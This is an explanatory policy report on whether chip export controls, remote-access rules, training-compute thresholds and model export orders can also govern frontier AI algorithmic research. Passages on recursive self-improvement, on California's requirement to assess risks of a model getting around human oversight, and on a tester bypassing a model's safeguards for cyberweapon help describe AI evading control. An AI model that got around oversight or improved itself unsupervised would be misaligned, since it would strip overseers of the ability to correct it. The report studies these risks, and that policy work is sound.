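# Whether compute-based controls can regulate frontier AI research as well as chip purchases

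## How chips, computing power and algorithms combine in a frontier model

In AI policy, "compute" means computing power, and compute governance means regulating AI through it. A government can decide who may buy AI chips, who may rent them, or how large a training job a company may run before legal duties begin. Chips suit this purpose because officials can find and count them. But companies also make AI more capable by researching methods that get more out of the chips they already have, and a rule about chips may not cover that research.

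A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a collection of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the model better at predicting the next token. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to training into data, algorithms and compute, all of which depend on human expertise. Algorithms include the model's architecture and the procedure that trains it. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

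### Chips and operations

Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, vast numbers of which can happen at the same time. AI chips are specialized for this parallel arithmetic. Nvidia sells the most, while Google and Amazon design their own. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, reports that one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Nvidia's H100, which the industry now uses as its unit of comparison, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022.

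Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. FLOP measure the amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. H100-class chips peak at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026) use this figure to calculate training costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 percent of the peak because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

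The difference between total operations and operations per second matters for research too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, points out that some advances take many operations to develop because researchers must train large models to test them. A better way of splitting a job across thousands of chips may take very few operations to develop, but testing it requires a large number of chips.

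Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

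### The size of a training run

For a standard language model there is a simple estimate of the total work in training:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active ones.

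Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists the same figure and attributes it to Meta. At 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 would need roughly 3,000 years for this run, ten thousand would need about 111 days, and a hundred thousand about 11 days. The total FLOP is the same in each case, so a limit on how many chips a company may own slows the run down, while a limit on the FLOP in a training run applies however long the run takes. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times as much as Llama 3.1.

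Outsiders can do this calculation for Llama because Meta published the numbers, but many developers don't publish theirs. Epoch AI had to base its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and it says such estimates may be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. A regulator applying a FLOP limit therefore needs the developer's own records.

### Getting more from the same compute

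Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) offers a way to measure it by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. If that compute halves in a year, compute efficiency has doubled. Better data usually counts as algorithmic progress, along with better model designs and training procedures.

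Researchers combine the two sources of improvement in a single quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a model's capability C as dependent on the product A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and, a year later, trains its successor with the same amount, after better methods have tripled A. The successor should be about as capable as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the old methods. An official who looked only at FLOP would see two identical runs. The developer could also use the better methods to reproduce the first model with a third of the compute. Tripling in a year is at the low end of published estimates, which *The Closing Window* (2026) puts at 3 to 60 times a year.

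In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) held compute fixed to compare the effects of newer data and newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours' work for one H100, the newer data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, matching the results of the 2025 data and recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have taken about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with those of 2019.

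The factor of 44 can't be assumed to hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and they think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs workable, which a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure. The benefits of many algorithms also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how a design might reduce the compute needed by about 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of four at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may account for much of what earlier work had measured as progress in algorithms. A therefore varies with scale, and multiplying a single value of it by T is a convenient approximation.

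A model can keep improving after pretraining, the first phase, in which it reads text. The formula with the 6 applies to that phase. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces what worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but a measure of pretraining alone would have missed the gain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the last.

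A finished model can still improve with little or no additional training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, and that letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it adds nothing to its training compute.

### What a frontier developer does with its chips

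Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American frontier developers. Its central estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between running its products and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. They found shares of 12.3 percent and 22.6 percent at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that are never released. The final runs' share of actual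 computing operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does. If OpenAI's 2024 proportion held in 2025, its final training runs took roughly a twentieth of its total compute spending.

Developers also use their own models to do work, which *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls internal inference. This includes running coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software over many steps with little supervision. When such agents help to develop the next model, the paper counts them as part of capabilities R&D, which it defines as research, experiments and training meant to make models more capable.

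This use of chips opens the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the contribution of AI to research as

N = K × C^γ

where N is the effective number of AI researchers, K is the compute on which they run, C is the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly capability counts. If γ is 1, a model twice as capable does the work of twice as many researchers on the same chips. Their research raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute and with it the capability of the next model, and that increases N again. Nothing in this loop strictly requires the stock of chips to grow. On the other hand, researchers of any kind need chips for their experiments as well, and a shortage there could slow the whole loop down.

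The prospect of AI systems improving themselves is close enough to worry AI companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

### Where a rule can apply

A government that wants to influence all this can step in at five points.

| Point | What officials would look at | Who would have to comply |
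|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Number and performance of the chips | Chip companies, exporters and buyers |
| Renting chips | Chip-hours and the identity of the customer | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Running a large training run | Total FLOP | The developer |
| Dividing compute between research and other uses | Chip-hours for each purpose | The developer |
| The research itself | What people investigate, apply and share | Researchers and their employers |

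The leading developers mostly rent their computing power, so a rule about chip purchases may bind Microsoft or Amazon but not OpenAI, unless a rule about renting accompanies it. A rule about training runs does bind the developer, but it usually applies only above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, and the many smaller experiments stay below that. A rule about how developers divide their compute would cover those experiments, but someone would have to decide which work counts as capabilities R&D, and Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a definition and treat work that needs little computation as negligible. This simplification is reasonable only if such work rarely produces important advances.

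The first four points in the table regulate inputs, while the fifth regulates ideas and people. Sastry and colleagues describe algorithms, data and trained models as easily shareable goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A chip, by contrast, can be in only one place, and a cloud company can cut off access to it. An engineer who knows a new training method can share it elsewhere, and Denain and Wu add that competitors sometimes gain just from learning that something is possible. Any law at the fifth point would have to address what researchers may study and whom they may tell.

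### The question and the main views

Can rules at the first four points govern what happens at the fifth, and if not, what should replace or supplement them? The answer depends largely on the factual questions of how much compute it takes to develop a new algorithm and how fast efficiency gains undermine a fixed limit. People who have considered both questions still disagree about what the law should cover.

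Some argue that controlling computing power already controls research, because researchers need chips to test which ideas work at scale. Dean and Larsen want to limit the compute a company uses for capabilities R&D and move the rest to other uses. Supporters of waiting periods would make developers wait a set time after training a new model before using it to improve later ones. Advocates of direct restrictions want the law to limit the research itself, because an advance that needs few chips can escape any limit on chips. Others would regulate finished models and the companies that make them, regardless of how much compute went into the work.

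## What existing rules reach: chip sales, rented computing, training runs and finished models

No law in force in the United States or the European Union limits how much computing power a company may use for AI research. Existing rules restrict which foreign companies may obtain advanced chips and place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. In June 2026 the US government also used export law to take two finished models off the market. Most of these rules affect a company's internal research only incidentally, and the effect depends heavily on where the company is headquartered.

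### Selling chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what American technology may go abroad and who may receive it. Since October 2022, BIS has tightened its controls on AI chips in stages, largely to keep Chinese companies from getting enough chips to develop frontier models.

The agency rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 in 16-bit arithmetic has a rating of 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800 TPP. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the rating is the same.

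According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter would therefore need a license to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland.

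BIS does grant some licenses. In its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency agreed to consider sales to China case by case for chips rated below 21,000 TPP, which include Nvidia's H200. The rule's conditions cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sent to American customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

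The Biden administration had planned much broader controls in its AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and caps on how many chips some of them could import. It would have exempted small buyers, up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. American companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

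These controls don't affect the research of an American company that buys its chips at home. BIS doesn't ask which algorithms a buyer plans to study. The controls make research harder for a Chinese company in the same way they hinder the rest of its work, by leaving it with fewer chips.

### Renting chips

For years a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls therefore did not stop a data center in, say, Malaysia from renting out American chips to customers who would have needed a license to import them.

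BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency still accepts comments. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions on chips. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal rules now use for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.)

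The rule attaches a license condition to the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or the D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS will judge applications case by case.

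Several provisions make the line harder to dodge:

- **Linked data centers.** The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one site or spread across several, if the operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** A data center may acquire its chips for permitted customers and later begin serving Chinese companies above the line. At that point its owner or operator needs a license, even if someone else made the original purchase.
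- **Existing customers.** Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions."
- **Five more countries.** Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

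Some of this may change. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also says the agency's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to dispute.

At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the line. If they run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed for a year, they perform

760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

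or about 10²⁵. Training Llama 3.1 on them would take four years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than fifty. A Chinese company that stays under the line can't train a frontier-sized model on rented chips in any useful time, which is roughly what BIS intended. The agency describes its target as a level of computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models.

A company could still do a lot of research with 760 H100s. They would finish one of Patel and Han's 10¹⁹-FLOP test runs every 33 seconds. In a year, they could complete more than 900,000 of these runs, or more than 900 experiments a thousand times as large. Small experiments also don't need to run in the same building, so a company could apparently spread them over several unlinked data centers and stay below the threshold at each. The rule does make it difficult to check whether a method still works at frontier scale.

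According to BIS's summary, the rule exempts only one use of the chips, commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products. Research gets no exemption and no special restriction. The license requirement for remote access doesn't cover an American company's research, whether in Texas or on rented chips in Singapore.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. If enacted, it would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. BIS could then regulate the rental of computing power directly, where it now has to work through the shipment of chips. The bill would still not cover American laboratories.

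### Training runs

Rules about training runs apply to the leading American developers. The first was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government when they planned or carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the resulting model and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and the rules now in force come from Europe or individual US states.

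Legislators chose training compute for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points to scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and a model's errors. More compute generally means fewer errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. A company can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the company's technical secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

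*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, says this last feature benefits academic institutions and individual researchers as well. The drafters of these laws thus left out low-compute research at least partly on purpose, because they were looking for models that might be dangerous and small experiments seemed unlikely to produce any.

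Heim and Koessler think a threshold should serve mainly as an initial filter for finding such models. A model above the threshold should trigger a notification to officials and then evaluations of what it can do. The results should determine which safeguards the developer has to adopt. A regulator might impose some precautions based on compute alone, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler favor this limited role because compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. Some large models may be harmless, while some small ones, such as specialized models for biology, may be harmful.

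Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this overlooks the thresholds' purpose, which is to select models for evaluation. Selecting some harmless models does little damage, since the evaluations will clear them. This is a good answer for models above the threshold but a weaker one for models below it, which are never selected for evaluation. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these to other laws and have regulators revise the threshold over time. They also suggest combining it with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users.

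A compute threshold applies when someone plans or carries out a large training run, so research on a new algorithm falls outside it until a developer uses the algorithm in such a run.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the European Commission can update. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware against intruders.

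Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission may still learn of a large model before its release, because the provider's duty to notify can arise during training. But the Act gives it no authority over the experiments that produced the training method.

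The Act is harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research. The company could argue that the Act doesn't apply because it has not placed the model on the European market. The Commission could respond by citing the Act's preamble, which relaxes the rules for purely internal use but says that the relevant obligations should always apply to models with systemic risk. The outcome is uncertain because a preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself.

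California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, even if they haven't released it. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by their consequences, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

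This framework must cover the risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

That brings SB 53 closer to regulating research than any of the other laws here. If a large developer used a new model to help build its successor, its framework would have to address the catastrophic risks of doing so. But the developer wouldn't need permission or have to disclose any improvement in its training methods. If its engineers found the improvement through small experiments without help from a frontier model, the provisions on internal use wouldn't apply.

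New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ compute threshold and revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

**What counts as training compute.** Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run and, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes all activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

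Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning adds very little compute, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, which would force regulators to keep remeasuring it. These points were reasonable in 2024, although even then Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The gains from reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3 make the broader European and Californian definitions look like the better choice.

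Even a broad definition counts only the compute that goes into a particular model, which leaves out most of a developer's R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of them for R&D at 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete around a hundred separate runs of just under 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, all below California's threshold. Real experiments use chips less efficiently, and most are far smaller.

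### Finished models

The Diffusion Rule added an entry to the American export control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the parameters a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, after BIS had gone a year and a half without enforcing it.

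In the meantime the government had found another way to control a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States," according to the company's description quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

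The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

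The letter imposed what export lawyers call an "is informed" requirement. BIS can tell a single company in writing, confidentially and without the usual public rulemaking, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought this gave the government a plausible legal framework. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which came out after Bloomberg had published the letter's text, was more skeptical.

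One problem lay in the two provisions the Commerce Department cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The larger problem was whether anything had been exported. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, but someone who types a question to Fable sees only the answer, and the weights stay on the servers. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as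 a service outside the regulations.

The government might have answered that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that certain answers would themselves count as controlled technology because they contain information necessary to build, for example, tools for cyberattacks. That might justify blocking the dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

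The government's case was strongest for foreign employees with direct access to model weights, the smallest group affected. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them probably counts as a release. The June order therefore affected research inside Anthropic, since it governed which staff could work with the company's best models. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. Over time, it would also make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

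The letter still restricted only two named models. It didn't limit how Anthropic trained its next model, and the company's American employees could have kept developing new algorithms without a license. Export law excludes published research and much fundamental research. A company's secret training methods fall under neither exclusion, so a future administration might try to extend the deemed-export rule to them, but it would first have to establish that they are controlled technology.

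No court settled these questions before the order ended. A software company sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the model's answers were informational material. Anthropic then agreed to additional safeguards. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on June 30, after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the ban was hard to sustain because similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

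Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to create a more regular process. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), government agencies would choose benchmarks to identify frontier models, and developers could then submit those models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners." The benchmarks would measure what a model can do, so the process needs no FLOP threshold. The order also stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

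Developers may have drawn a different conclusion from what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched the model widely only after the administration approved. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the process is voluntary in name only.

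Even so, the process concerns release, so a developer could finish a model and use it internally for months to improve the next one before the 30 days became relevant. It is unknown whether the government asks about such use. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

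## The case that control of computing power also controls research

Some analysts think control of chips already amounts to control of research. A researcher who has an idea but no chips can't find out whether the idea works. If that is true of most ideas that matter, the officials who decide who gets chips also influence how fast AI research moves, even if they never look at an algorithm.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

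The argument goes back to Sastry and colleagues, who compared the inputs to AI in 2024 and chose compute as the one a government could realistically control. Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in data centers that can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can quantify it by counting chips and looking up their specifications. The supply is also concentrated, since TSMC dominates manufacturing and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes.

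Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low for both detectability and excludability, and note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control what people think about and whom they work with.

The paper describes three uses of compute. Visibility means learning who is developing what, for example by making cloud companies report their largest customers. Allocation means steering chips toward some projects and away from others. Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations by cutting off compute to a developer that breaks the rules or by building limits into the hardware.

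Allocation has the most direct bearing on research. A government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers make each year, though this would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories. It could instead buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them gradually, as a central bank manages the money supply. In one example, the managers of this "compute reserve" decide that AI is advancing too fast, fill half of each order from the previous six months, and hold back the other half for at least another six months.

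Sastry and colleagues say in a footnote that a reserve would slow progress without reversing it, because developers would keep the chips they had and the reserve would affect algorithms only indirectly. They don't claim that it would control research, and they disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

They concede a further weakness. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of reaching any given capability, so each year people can do more with amounts of compute too small for a government to regulate sensibly. Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that as the cost of a capability falls, the compute behind it becomes harder to detect and withhold.

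They reply that the effect depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best models at any time will come from the few developers with the most chips, and a government can regulate those developers through their chips. This works for dangers that come only from the most advanced models of the day, but not for a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands, because that capability eventually becomes cheap. Heim and colleagues accept that compute may be the wrong tool for regulating small specialized models, and mention AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than people could with fewer than 10²³ training operations.

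The reply also concerns who trains the best models. Someone could discover a better training method without being able to afford a frontier run, so the argument needs another step to show that controlling computing power also controls research.

### When the researchers run on chips

Compute controls restrict research more directly when the research is automated. Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, but AI systems doing research also need chips to think. A limit on compute therefore restricts the research workforce as well as the experiments it can run.

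Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes the strongest version of this argument. If AI systems become able to design their own successors, the company expects the pace of progress to be "determined entirely by the availability of compute." Even without that ability, it says, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The speed of this work depends on how many experiments a company can run at once and how quickly the results come back.

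Anthropic also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. A hypothetical project might need 60 days of thinking and programming and 40 days of waiting for experiments. If AI agents do the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days rather than 100, and experiments account for 40 of them. Further improvement in the agents can save at most six more days. More chips might shorten the wait for experiments, and fewer chips would lengthen it. On this reasoning, automation makes research more dependent on compute.

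Evidence suggests that the automation is well under way. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. In November, the independent evaluator METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI doing the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

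Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was not convinced by Anthropic's account. He told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that more AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap." That was a fair criticism of a measure based on lines of code, but METR's later finding is harder to dismiss because it concerns the capabilities of the resulting models.

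A more serious problem is that Anthropic qualifies its claim about compute, adding in brackets that the pace could also depend on how quickly AI systems discover more efficient algorithms. In the formula N = K × C^γ, if a government holds the chips K constant, the effective number of researchers N will still grow as the models' capability C improves. More efficient ways of running models would also increase N. A compute limit therefore sets the size of the workforce only at a given level of technology, which the workforce is meant to improve.

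The argument is stronger for experiments, but how strong depends on their size. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, around half the 2022 price of a single H100. No chip rule would have prevented that experiment. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A lab with few chips could have made the discovery but couldn't have learned that it worked less well at scale. Barnett found that many past innovations also needed few chips, so the dispute is largely about how often a small experiment is enough.

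### What a lead in chips is worth

US policy has kept Chinese companies short of chips since 2022, which provides a rough test of the argument. If the argument is right, these companies should do research more slowly, and several analysts say they do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that a country with more compute can try more approaches. The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that the breakthroughs that make AI more efficient also come from experiments that need compute, so a lead in chips tends to reinforce itself.

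In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates how much a compute advantage speeds up research. He puts the US advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, and the advantage of one leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. He estimates that this lab-level advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs have equally capable models. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

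Those two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.9. If this held generally, taking away half of a lab's chips would slow its research by about 30 percent, and halving its speed would require taking away three quarters. Controlling chips would then give a government real but fairly weak control of research. The estimate is rough, and nobody has tested it by removing a frontier lab's chips.

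Parrack concludes that the United States could slow its own AI research and still have far more compute than China for other uses. If China had 1 unit of compute and the United States had 9, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for using AI in the economy and the military, 17 times China's remaining half unit.

One difficulty is that labs, rather than countries, do the research. Parrack considers whether China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If a leading American lab had 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese labs, the four together would have slightly more than the American lab, whatever the national totals were.

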